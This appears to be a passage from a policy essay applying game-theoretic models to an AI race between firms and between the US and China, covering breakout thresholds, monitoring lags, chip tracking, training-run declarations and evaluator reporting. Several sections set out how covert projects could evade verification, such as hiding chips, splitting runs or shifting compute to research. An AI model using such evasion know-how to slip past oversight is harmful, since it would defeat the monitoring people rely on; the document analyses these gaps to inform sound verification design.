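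Below 0.5, both firms do better racing than pacing, so no amount of openness helps. At 1.0 or above, a firm loses more from the added danger than it gains from secret progress, even if its rival never responds. The length of the lag matters only between these values. Both firms racing is still an equilibrium at every lag, so a short lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

A discount rate of 3 implies a time unit much longer than a year for any ordinary company, so the earlier annual figures (α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and g = 0.5) are easier to interpret. If both firms discount the future at 30 percent a year, pacing survives a lag of up to 1.1 years when the danger is 11 percent a year and up to 2.4 years when it is 12 percent.

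Those lags are longer than AI companies usually keep a model to themselves, but they apply to an ordinary commercial race, not to a breakout in which the cheater's lead keeps growing. Long before its release, a hidden model could also do harm or speed up research on its successor. An agreement could then tolerate only a shorter lag, perhaps a much shorter one.

### Waiting to see the other side stop

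Monitoring also affects whether rivals can begin a pause. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh use a separate model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) to examine why.

Two firms develop AI at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. The danger comes from developing more advanced AI and ends when both have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, they will go no further than the point where a firm would choose to stop if its rival's technology were frozen at the same level. Either firm can stop there knowing that the other will see it and stop too.

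For example, suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit by 30 percent a year and its rival's progress lowers it by 10 percent, while the risk of disaster starts at 5 percent a year and doubles annually. Both firms stop when the risk reaches 30 percent a year, after about 2.6 years. By then the accumulated chance of disaster is also 30 percent. If they could bind themselves to stop at the best time for both, they would stop after two years, when the accumulated chance is about 19 percent. So even with perfect monitoring, they go further than either would like.

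If a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay, and that delay is long enough on average, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. In the main numerical example, the average delay would have to exceed 15 time units, although a continuing race would end in disaster after one unit on average. Almost any monitoring is therefore fast enough in that example, provided each firm is sure that the other is rational.

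Doubt about the rival does much more damage. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be "crazy", by which they mean that it will never stop, and find three zones of trust:

- When trust is low, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- At intermediate levels, rational firms may stop immediately, but racing forever is also an equilibrium.
- When trust is high, racing forever becomes unlikely between two rational firms. In the example, if each thinks the other is as likely to be rational as not and news takes half a time unit on average, the chance is below 1 percent.

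Faster monitoring can keep firms from stopping, unless it is fast enough that one will stop first. Suppose each firm sees only about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 time units on average, the two can still stop together on an agreed date, because waiting for proof would mean racing through a long period of danger. When the average delay is between about 2.3 and 0.56 units, that period is short enough that each firm prefers that the other stop first, so neither stops. Below 0.56 units, a firm is willing to stop first because a rational rival will follow almost immediately.

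This suggests that Washington and Beijing should be careful about announcing a pause that each will begin once its satellites confirm that the other has paused. A common starting date might work better unless confirmation were very quick. But the model is of little use for studying how to enforce a pause that has begun, because its firms cannot restart or pretend to have stopped. Nobody can therefore break out of a pause or threaten to resume racing. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms could restart, threats to do so might support earlier stops, but also longer races.

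The danger might also persist after both firms had stopped, for example because existing models remained in use. If the danger were high but steady, firms would then have no reason to stop, because stopping would not reduce it.

### Chips on record and chips in hiding

Large data centers are the easiest part of an AI project to watch. They use as much electricity as a city, and only a few companies can design or make their chips. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records. They then move the chips into data centers that each side can audit. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a government using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

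The project's own rule for runaway progress, that ten times as many chips make progress about five times as fast, gives a similar result. If a breakout would take a year with all the chips that existed in 2030, it would take about 19 years with 1.5 percent of them. Even a rival with poor intelligence could catch a breakout that slow. If the rival needed five years on average to find it and one more to respond, the breakout would finish first only about 3 percent of the time.

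Better software could change this quickly. If a tenfold gain in efficiency helped as much as ten times the chips, the hidden project would need less than four years and would escape 57 percent of the time. The AI Futures Project also wants AI companies to publish all their research. That would make each company's work easier to see, but it would also give the hidden project every published improvement. Astral Codex Ten expects efficiency gains to end this kind of agreement eventually, because once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, anyone might be hiding enough hardware to do it.

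In the scenario, the AI Futures Project gives a covert Chinese project less than a 10 percent chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough, and concludes that China would have no reason to try. A reader of its blog objects that China might sign the deal and run the project anyway, because the deal would slow the United States whether or not the project succeeded.

The objection has some force in the running example. The threshold of 2/9 assumes that a failed breakout always leads to a race, but if nobody discovers A's failed project, A keeps its 3 a year from restraint. Let q be the chance that B catches A. A very patient A then gains by cheating if

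10p + q + 3(1 − p − q) > 3,

which simplifies to p > 2q/7. If p is 10 percent, A cheats unless it sees at least a 35 percent chance of getting caught. Keeping p low is therefore insufficient if slow projects also tend to stay secret.

The scenario's team is unsure of its estimates. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects, and the day after the scenario came out, Larsen (2026) called for more research on them in *Plan A*, a post on further work. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman rejects the claim that the parties would not need to trust each other. He argues that they would still have to trust the initial declarations of chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. He also points out that, by the project's own account, many of the systems it needs do not exist yet.

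The declarations look like the most serious of these problems. Under the same rule, hiding 5 percent of the chips instead of 1.5 percent would cut the time one side needed from 19 years to about eight.

### Cheating inside a declared data center

A developer that breaks out using chips everyone knows about has far more computing power than a covert project, and inspectors have to work out what the chips are being used for. Daley considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain size before it began. A large run is fairly visible, but size is only a rough guide to capability. A more efficient method could produce a forbidden level of capability from a permitted run. Letting a model reason for longer can also give it new abilities without further training. A developer could also split a large run among several companies or countries,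 and inspectors would then have to work out which pieces belonged together.

Automated AI research makes a breakout harder to detect because much of it consists of running existing models and many smaller experiments. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose recording how a company uses all its computing power. In their illustration, research on new capabilities takes 66 percent of computing power without pacing. With pacing, it takes 20 percent and serving customers takes 51 percent. The same records could help verify that a company waits before letting a new model work on its successor, as Amodei has proposed.

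Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If this means 6 percent of a company's total computing power, a company limited to 20 percent could secretly use 26 percent. By the rule above, that would make research about 20 percent faster, which is useful but far short of a breakout.

The company could gain much more by openly moving chips from serving customers to research. That would give it about 3.5 times as much computing power for research, and research might go 2.4 times as fast. Customers would notice within hours, so the monitoring lag would be close to zero. Whether the breakout succeeded would then depend on how fast the other side could respond.

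People inside a company may notice things that do not appear in records, such as a sudden reorganization around an unreleased model. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that companies publish how far they have automated AI research, and that Congress protect whistleblowers and require incident reports. Whistleblowers could expose a breakout that auditors had missed, but they would probably be less useful in a secret government project, where they might go to prison for speaking out.

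Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators such as METR to shorten the lag in their pacing model. An evaluator who can see internal models doesn't have to wait for their release. But the rival must also learn what the evaluator has seen. Suppose evaluators notice a four-month breakout after two weeks on average and B needs a month to respond. If they can tell B immediately, B responds too late about 0.2 percent of the time. If they first need two months to get permission, B is too late 14 percent of the time.

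The arrangements of 2026 are closer to the second case, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's findings show. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the redactions, since the removed details could help others build stronger AI, but a rival could not base a quick response on what remained. An evaluator who reported only to the American government would also do little to reassure China.

### When inspections reveal too much

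States could solve much of the detection problem by letting inspectors see everything, but they seldom agree to this because inspections can also expose military secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that no deal is possible when the transparency needed to deter cheating would let the other side gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the deal.

Their model shows how the need for transparency grows. Let λ now be the chance that a secret weapons program succeeds in one period, and τ the chance that the other side detects a program that has not yet succeeded. The cheater loses S, the value of the deal, if the program comes to light. It gains G if the program succeeds, compared with what it would get under punishment. If the program itself costs almost nothing, a deal can deter cheating when

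(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG.

Suppose G is three times S. If the program has a 10 percent chance of success per period, the other side must detect it at least 22 percent of the time. If the chance of success is 30 percent, the required detection rate rises to 86 percent. Faster weapons development therefore requires much more intrusive monitoring.

Coe and Vaynman find this conflict between transparency and security in several failed or limited agreements. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspections, even after suspending its weapons programs, because it feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to keep Germany weak. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

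AI data centers fall between warships and the cases where inspections failed. They are large and hard to hide, but the same chips may serve companies, intelligence agencies and the military. Daley worries that even limited records could reveal how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power, or which sites do secret work. AI would also make it easier to draw such conclusions from old records. A government that feared this would share less, leaving more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the deal could then use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections.

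To limit leaks, Daley proposes monitoring systems that reveal whether a side is complying and as little else as possible, and that let the inspected side check what they record. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but he thinks nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile state.

Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if inspections revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat and however slow the response. With perfect monitoring, a cheater would do no better than it would have done without a deal. A deal would also save both sides the cost of arming and responding, and they could divide the savings so that each was better off.

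This depends on their assumption that arming and conflict waste value overall, so it does not refute the argument that nothing can deter a decisive breakout. In the running example, restraint gives A and B a combined 6 a year, while a successful breakout gives A alone 10, so B cannot compensate A for giving up a breakout that is certain to succeed. If dominance were worth only 5 a year, B could give A 2 of its own 3 each year, leaving A with 5 without a breakout and B with 1 instead of 0. Perfect monitoring can therefore make a deal possible only if the winner gains less from dominance than both sides together gain from restraint.

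### Why a leader might refuse to be watched

Even if monitoring is safe and effective, both sides have to want it. Daley thinks an agreement to warn each other about large training runs is plausible if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. If a large enough lead would be decisive, the side that expected to get it would have little reason to accept a warning system that might prevent it from doing so.

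In the running example, the leader would refuse a warning system if it thought it was more likely than its rival to try to break out first. Suppose that without the system one side will eventually try, with a 50 percent chance of success, and that a failed attempt leads to ordinary racing. In the long run, the side that tries first gets an average of 5.5 a year and the other gets 0.5. Suppose also that the system would make both sides keep the agreement, which is worth 3 a year to each. A side with an even chance of being first would expect 3 a year either way and be indifferent. A leader that put its chance of being first at 60 percent would expect 3.5 a year without the system and refuse it, while its rival would expect 2.5 and want it.

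The *AI 2040* scenario has the same difficulty. Astral Codex Ten notes that China, being behind, would have an extra reason to accept an enforced tie. America's consent is harder to explain without the scenario's assumption that the country makes only good choices.

The leader would be more willing to accept a warning system if a breakout endangered both sides. Suppose a decisive breakout had a 20 percent chance of ending in a disaster worth −10 a year to each side. The first to try would then average 3.5 and the other −0.5, and the leader would refuse the warning system only if it thought its chance of being first was above 87.5 percent. A government is less likely to be that confident before either side has fully automated its AI research, so a warning system may be easier to negotiate then than after one side has pulled ahead.

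## Does uncertainty about how decisive the advantage is restore deterrence?

Nobody knows whether a breakout would bring permanent dominance, but that doubt alone makes no difference to a government that simply maximizes its expected payoff. Doubt encourages restraint when failure would do great harm or when leaders dislike risk, but it also leaves room for one overconfident government to break out, or for a frightened one to strike first.

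### Only the average estimate counts

In the running example, a breakout gives a very patient A 10 a year if it succeeds and 1 if it fails, so it is worth 1 + 9p, where p is the probability of success. If A is sure that p is 20 percent, the breakout is worth 2.8, slightly less than the 3 A gets from restraint. If A instead thinks p is equally likely to be 0 or 40 percent, the breakout is worth either 1 or 4.6, which also averages 2.8. A keeps the agreement in both cases. If A thought p was equally likely to be 10 or 50 percent, it would break out, because the average of 30 percent is above the threshold of 2/9, or about 22 percent.

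*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether anyone can form a sensible estimate. It compares people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. That may be right, but a government still has to choose, and whatever it does amounts to treating p as above or below the threshold.

When several things are uncertain at once, A has to average the final payoffs rather than the thresholds, and the two can give different answers. Suppose A thinks dominance is equally likely to be worth 5 or 21 a year. Dominance is then worth 13 on average, which gives a threshold of 17 percent. Averaging the separate thresholds for 5 and 21, which are 50 and 10 percent, would give 30 percent.

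Doubt about how long dominance would last also weakens deterrence. At δ = 0.99, a known 5 percent chance that dominance collapses each year is enough to deter A even from a breakout that is certain to succeed. But suppose A thinks there is a 50 percent chance that dominance would be permanent and a 50 percent chance that it would face a 10 percent risk of collapse each year. The average risk is still 5 percent, but the breakout is now worth 5.9, because A has a 50 percent chance of getting 10 a year forever. Even a 15 percent chance that dominance is permanent would be enough to tempt A. The short life of the American nuclear monopoly is therefore reassuring only if we think it makes permanent dominance very unlikely.

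Uncertainty can strengthen deterrence if the breakouts most likely to succeed are also the most dangerous. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, p is 60 percent and a decisive breakout has a 40 percent chance of ending in a disaster worth −10 a year. If it is slow, p is 20 percent and there is no danger of disaster. If A used only the averages, a p of 40 percent and a 20 percent chance of disaster, it would be indifferent between breaking out and keeping the agreement. But a breakout is worth 1.6 in the fast case and 2.8 in the slow one, an average of 2.2, so A does better by keeping the agreement.

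### If failure means war

Breaking off all relations after a failed breakout would raise the threshold from 22 to 42 percent. If failure instead led to a war worth Q = −10 a year to A, the threshold would be

p* = (R − Q)/(W − Q) = (3 + 10)/(10 + 10) = 0.65.

A would then keep the agreement unless it thought its chance of success was above 65 percent.

The threat has to be credible. Once A's breakout has failed, B gets 1 a year by racing and perhaps −10 by going to war, so it has no reason to start a war deliberately. The failed attempt could more plausibly cause a war directly, for example if A tried to disable B's missiles and missed some. The table shows how the threshold depends on the chance that failure leads to war.

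| Chance that a failed breakout leads to war | Highest p at which a very patient A keeps the agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 100% | 65% |

Nuclear deterrence relies on the same reasoning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a state whose first strike would destroy its rival's arsenal with probability π. If the strike costs I to launch and failure brings a disaster of size D, the state attacks only if the prize is worth more than

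(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If an attack has an even chance of success and launching it carries no separate penalty, the threat of disaster deters it whenever the disaster would be at least as large as the prize, so a worse disaster deters attacks for larger prizes. The paper argues that this does not hold in a race to AGI, where the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision to go ahead because the loser has no second strike and waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely. This conclusion assumes that the winner dominates completely. If a failed bid for dominance could also start a war, the damage from that war would again affect the decision.

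A breakout attempt can also fail inside a data center, when A's automated research stalls. B may never learn that this happened, and would have little reason to fight over it if it did. A could try the research first and decide later whether to risk a confrontation. Fear of war therefore deters A more from using an AI lead to attack than from secretly trying to build one.

### How a cautious government would choose

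A risk-averse government prefers a sure payoff to a gamble with the same average. Suppose A values a yearly payoff of x at √x, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before. Restraint is then worth √3, or 1.73. A breakout is worth √10, or 3.16, if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. The threshold becomes

p* = (1.73 − 1)/(3.16 − 1) = 0.34.

A more cautious A, which valued x at its logarithm, would hold back for p up to 48 percent. Uncertainty about p itself doesn't change either version's decision, because both use their average estimate of p. They differ only in how they value winning and losing.

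Risk aversion can also make restraint look worse, because relying on a rival is a gamble too. Suppose A thinks that if it keeps the agreement, B may win permanent dominance almost immediately and leave A with 0, and that racing would prevent this. If A sees no chance of B winning this way, its threshold for breaking out is 22 percent when it is risk-neutral and 34 percent when it is risk-averse, using the square root. If A puts the chance at 30 percent, the thresholds fall to 12 and 10 percent. The risk-averse government is then slightly more willing to break out, because a failed breakout still leaves it with 1 a year. The two thresholds are equal when the chance that B wins is about 25 percent.

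A cautious government is a safer partner only if it mostly trusts its rival. Delaney notes that the United States may accept a greater risk of war if it fits "offensive realism", the theory that great powers seek as much power as they can get.

Malone and Spaniel (2021), in *High Valuations, Uncertainty, and War*, find that a risk-averse state unsure how highly its opponent values the prize may offer terms the opponent is more likely to accept, which can lead to peace. This is encouraging for open negotiations over AI limits, but it doesn't apply to a government planning a secret breakout, because that government makes no offer.

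Some people also dislike not knowing the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. If A judged each choice by the worst estimate it took seriously, and thought p could be anywhere from 0 to 40 percent, it would value a breakout at only 1 and hold back. But it would judge restraint the same way, so if it seriously thought B might be about to win, it would value restraint at close to 0 and prefer to race.

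### The most confident party decides

An agreement to hold back fails if even one party breaks out. If five developers or states each have an independent 10 percent chance of believing that p exceeds p*, the chance that at least one of them believes it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. With ten parties, it is 65 percent. Keeping it below 10 percent with five parties requires each party's own chance to be no more than about 2 percent.

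Ordinary errors of judgment could produce these figures. Suppose the true p is 15 percent for everyone, and each party's estimate is normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points. Each party then has about a 10 percent chance of estimating above the threshold. The highest of five estimates would average 21.6 percent, just below the threshold, and the highest of ten would average 23.7 percent, just above it. A party that breaks out has therefore probably overestimated its chances. If it fails, the others can punish it, but the agreement will still have broken down.

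The calculation exaggerates the danger if the parties rely on the same evidence. In the extreme case, all five would share one estimate and the chance would be only 10 percent. The calculation also treats all five as equally able to break out, although a state with few chips should know that its own p is far below that of the United States.

Abraham and colleagues study how beliefs affect a race in the one-round version of their RAND model, where the two countries choose only once between a baseline and an accelerated program. If both choose the same one, each has an even chance of being first. A country that accelerates alone is first with probability 1 − x, where x is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a cost c when AGI arrives, which stands for dangers such as uncontrolled AI or war. Let G be the extra value of coming first instead of second. When the other country chooses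 the baseline, accelerating pays if

(0.5 − x)G > c.

If this holds, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is larger, there is also an equilibrium in which both choose the baseline, though each must trust the other to do so. For example, if G = 100 and x = 25 percent, the threshold is c = 25.

Doubt about the size of the first-mover advantage lowers that threshold. If the countries think G is equally likely to be 100 or 0, they should use the average of 50, and a shared cost above 12.5 is enough to make restraint possible. Doubt about whether AGI will arrive doesn't lower the threshold in the one-round game, because it reduces the expected prize and the expected danger by the same proportion. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes uncertainty about whether and when a state can build superintelligence, along with the gap between the rivals, the winner's advantage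 and how much harm a catastrophe would do. It argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the situation the same way, which makes cooperation look easier than it may be. Suppose the shared cost is 10. One country thinks coming first is worth an extra 100, and the other thinks it is worth an extra 20. The first expects to gain 25 by accelerating, more than the cost, so it accelerates. The second would gain only 5 by accelerating alone, so it would hold back if the first did. But once the first accelerates, the second will suffer the shared cost whatever it does, so it accelerates too. One country that values coming first highly enough can therefore start a race the other would rather avoid.

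Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions and private information as limitations. They also assume that the shared danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and does not grow with the prize. If a second accelerating country increased that danger, the more cautious country would have some reason to hold back even after its rival had accelerated.

### Striking on a suspicion

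Uncertainty can also lead the side that fears a breakout to attack. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) models a state that can make a costly investment in arms that would later shift the balance of power. If its rival can see the investment, the threat of a preventive war deters the state from investing, however large the shift would be. If the rival might miss the investment, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and complete the shift before the rival can respond. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

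In *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013), Debs and Monteiro apply the theory to the American invasion of 2003. They argue that the September 11 attacks made the Bush administration more worried about an Iraqi nuclear weapon and less confident that its intelligence agencies would detect one in time. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in autumn 2002, but their results were ambiguous, and Washington wanted incontrovertible evidence of disarmament. Vice President Dick Cheney's "one percent doctrine" was to respond to unlikely but very serious threats as if they were certain. Iraq turned out to have no weapons of mass destruction.

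In the running example, let v be B's estimate of the chance that A is secretly carrying out a breakout that will succeed unless B stops it. If B does nothing, it gets −L a year when the suspicion is right and 3 when it is wrong. If B strikes, it ends both the breakout and the agreement, and gets 1. Ignoring the risk of war, a patient B strikes if

v > 2/(3 + L).

If domination by A is worth 0 to B, as in the original example, B strikes only when v is above 67 percent. If B considers domination as bad as a disaster, so that L = 10, a v of 15 percent is enough for B to strike. For B to strike when v is only 1 percent, it would have to put the loss at 197 a year, nearly a hundred times what it gives up by striking.

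B's decision depends as much on the harm it could suffer from striking as on its fear. If L is 10 but the strike has an even chance of starting a war worth −10 a year, B strikes only when v is above 58 percent. Debs and Monteiro give a similar explanation for why the United States invaded Iraq and not North Korea, which did have a nuclear program. North Korea could have inflicted heavy losses on the United States and its allies with conventional weapons. A North Korean bomb would also have changed less, because the United States already had few options for dealing with North Korea.

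The political scientist David Lake blames the Iraq war partly on bias and self-delusion on both sides, and argues that Washington ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its weapons programs. Debs and Monteiro reply that a rational government could have made the same choice with the information it had. On either account, a country that kept an AI agreement could still be attacked if its rival could not tell that it was complying. If the country had nuclear weapons, however, its rival would probably hesitate more than the United States did over Iraq.

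The transparency result also applies less well to AI than to nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapons program is a separate and costly investment, and a state has little reason to start one if it knows its rival will destroy it. Much of the work in automated AI research also earns the developer money, so the developer might begin even if it expected B to interrupt the final stage.

### When everyone can see the threshold coming

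Estimates of p will change as AI improves. Suppose both sides put p at 5 percent this year and expect it to rise by 5 points a year. Their estimate will pass the 22 percent threshold in the fifth year. If both expect only ordinary racing from then on, neither has a reason to hold back in the fourth year, and by backward induction the agreement collapses immediately. Sharing more of the benefits of AI, so that restraint was worth 4 instead of 3, would postpone the crossing to the seventh year, but the agreement would still unravel if both sides could foresee that date.

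An unknown date does less harm. Suppose that each year there is a chance k that new evidence pushes p permanently above the threshold, after which both sides race and get 1 a year. This acts like heavier discounting, and the threat of retaliation can still prevent ordinary cheating beforehand if

δ(1 − k) ≥ 0.5.

The agreement survives a yearly chance of up to 37.5 percent at δ = 0.8, but only up to 17 percent at δ = 0.6. The chance that AGI arrives plays a similar role in Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, although they acknowledge that the real chance may rise as knowledge accumulates.

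Uncertainty about when p will pass the threshold does not restore deterrence if both sides know the latest year it could happen. If they are sure it will happen within five years, they know that by the fifth year they will have nothing to lose by racing, and backward induction applies even if p could pass the threshold sooner. Uncertainty about the date helps only if another year of restraint always remains reasonably likely. Confident forecasts that a decisive advantage will become possible by a certain year could therefore damage an agreement well before that year, even if they are wrong.

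### When knowing the rival's strength makes a race more dangerous

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study how information affects safety once a race is under way. They generalize the race model of Armstrong and his colleagues by adding luck, so that the better performer does not always win. Each of two states chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which it subtracts from its randomly drawn capability to give its performance in the race. If state 1 outperforms state 2 by k, its chance of winning is

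1/(1 + e^(−mk)).

Emery-Xu and colleagues call m "decisiveness". It measures how reliably the better performer wins the race, not how lasting the victory would be. A lead of 0.5 gives a 73 percent chance of winning when m is 2 and a 95 percent chance when m is 6.

If the winner chose safety level s, the technology works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, where η is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to both states. A permanent advantage for the winner would make η high, since losing would be almost as bad as a disaster. Each state may know neither state's capability, only its own, or both.

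Higher decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety is more likely to change who wins. States that know nothing, even about themselves, are never more reckless on average than states that know only their own capability. Learning the rival's capability can make both states more careful if they are far apart, since the weaker one has little chance of catching up, but it leads both to sacrifice safety if they are close. When decisiveness is so high that the better performer always wins, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a lead of 0.9 allows full safety, while a lead of 0.09 leaves only a 10 percent chance that the technology works safely.

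In the main simulation, where η is 0.9, open information about both states is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. If the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, both states take less care, because each bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War examples. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Accurate information might have slowed that race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in satellites, and the United States launched its own four months later.

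These cases fit the theory but do little to test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues give one historical example for each combination of a small or large gap with private or public information, and each could have other explanations. For instance, the United States might have built its missiles anyway. Its haste to launch a satellite is also weak evidence that it took a serious risk of disaster.

The early history of the atomic bomb is more relevant to changing beliefs about decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible. American spending then rose steeply, and the researchers went ahead with the first test in 1945 even though Edward Teller still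 worried about igniting the atmosphere. Secrecy and willingness to take risks increased as certainty about the technology grew, but the war could also explain both increases.

The model has no repeated play and no agreements, so it cannot show directly whether uncertainty would sustain restraint. In the working-paper version, Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that they hold decisiveness fixed and do not let states spy on each other or choose what to reveal. They warn that unfounded hype about fast, certain progress can make a race more dangerous. Their 2023 example was excitement over large language models, which they contrasted with expert opinion that human-level AI was decades away. That example is less convincing now, but a government that overestimated decisiveness would still cut corners on safety without gaining the advantage it expected.

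### Should researchers publish evidence about decisiveness?

Publishing better evidence would make an agreement more stable in some cases and less stable in others, depending largely on what the parties already believe. Suppose A thinks p, the chance that a breakout would succeed, is equally likely to be 10 or 50 percent. The average of 30 percent is above A's threshold for breaking out, so without further evidence it does. If a study revealed the true figure, A would break out only if it was 50 percent, and the overall chance of a successful breakout would fall from 30 to 25 percent.

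If A instead thinks p is equally likely to be 0 or 40 percent, its average estimate is 20 percent and it keeps the agreement. A study that revealed the true value would lead A to break out in the half of cases where p is 40 percent, raising the overall chance of a successful breakout from 0 to 20 percent. The same study can therefore help when governments are already inclined to break out, but do harm when they are not.

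The best argument for publishing is that it could reduce disagreement. If five parties draw on the same evidence, it is less likely that one of them will have a wildly optimistic estimate. Publication could also calm a rival that was ready to strike because it wrongly feared a breakout was close. Abraham and colleagues think cooperation will require common knowledge of the dangers, where each country knows the other sees them too, and private studies cannot provide that knowledge.

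The argument against publishing a study is strongest if the study shows that a breakout is likely to work, or shows when one will become likely to work. Such a study could persuade a party that had never considered a breakout to attempt one, perhaps explain how to do it, and start the unravelling described above. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, two close rivals would also take less care if they learned how close they were.

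Even if nothing is published, the leading developer can learn about its advantage by measuring how much its own research has sped up. Suppose A privately discovers that p is 40 percent. It breaks out, and B is unprepared. If the finding were public, B could tighten its monitoring and prepare an early response, which might deter A. Publishing bad news then helps, provided B can act on it before A does. If B can't prepare in time, publication may only give it a reason to strike first or attempt its own breakout.

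Deterrence also depends on what B concludes from the evidence. Delaney points out that forecasting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder than tracking its development. Beijing could read that AI had doubled the pace of research and still not know whether its submarines were safe. Fudenberg and Koh consider a different kind of information, which AI models a company has, and find that revealing it promptly makes pacing easier to sustain in their model. A company can disclose such capabilities without publishing instructions for using them to gain dominance.

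If governments knew that evaluators published only reassuring results, such as evidence that rivals catch up quickly or that nuclear forces would survive, they would treat silence as bad news. It may be better for evaluators to announce in advance which questions they will study and to publish the overall answers whatever they are, while showing the most dangerous details first to those who could use them to stop a breakout. American evaluators would then have to tell Beijing things that Washington would probably prefer to keep secret.
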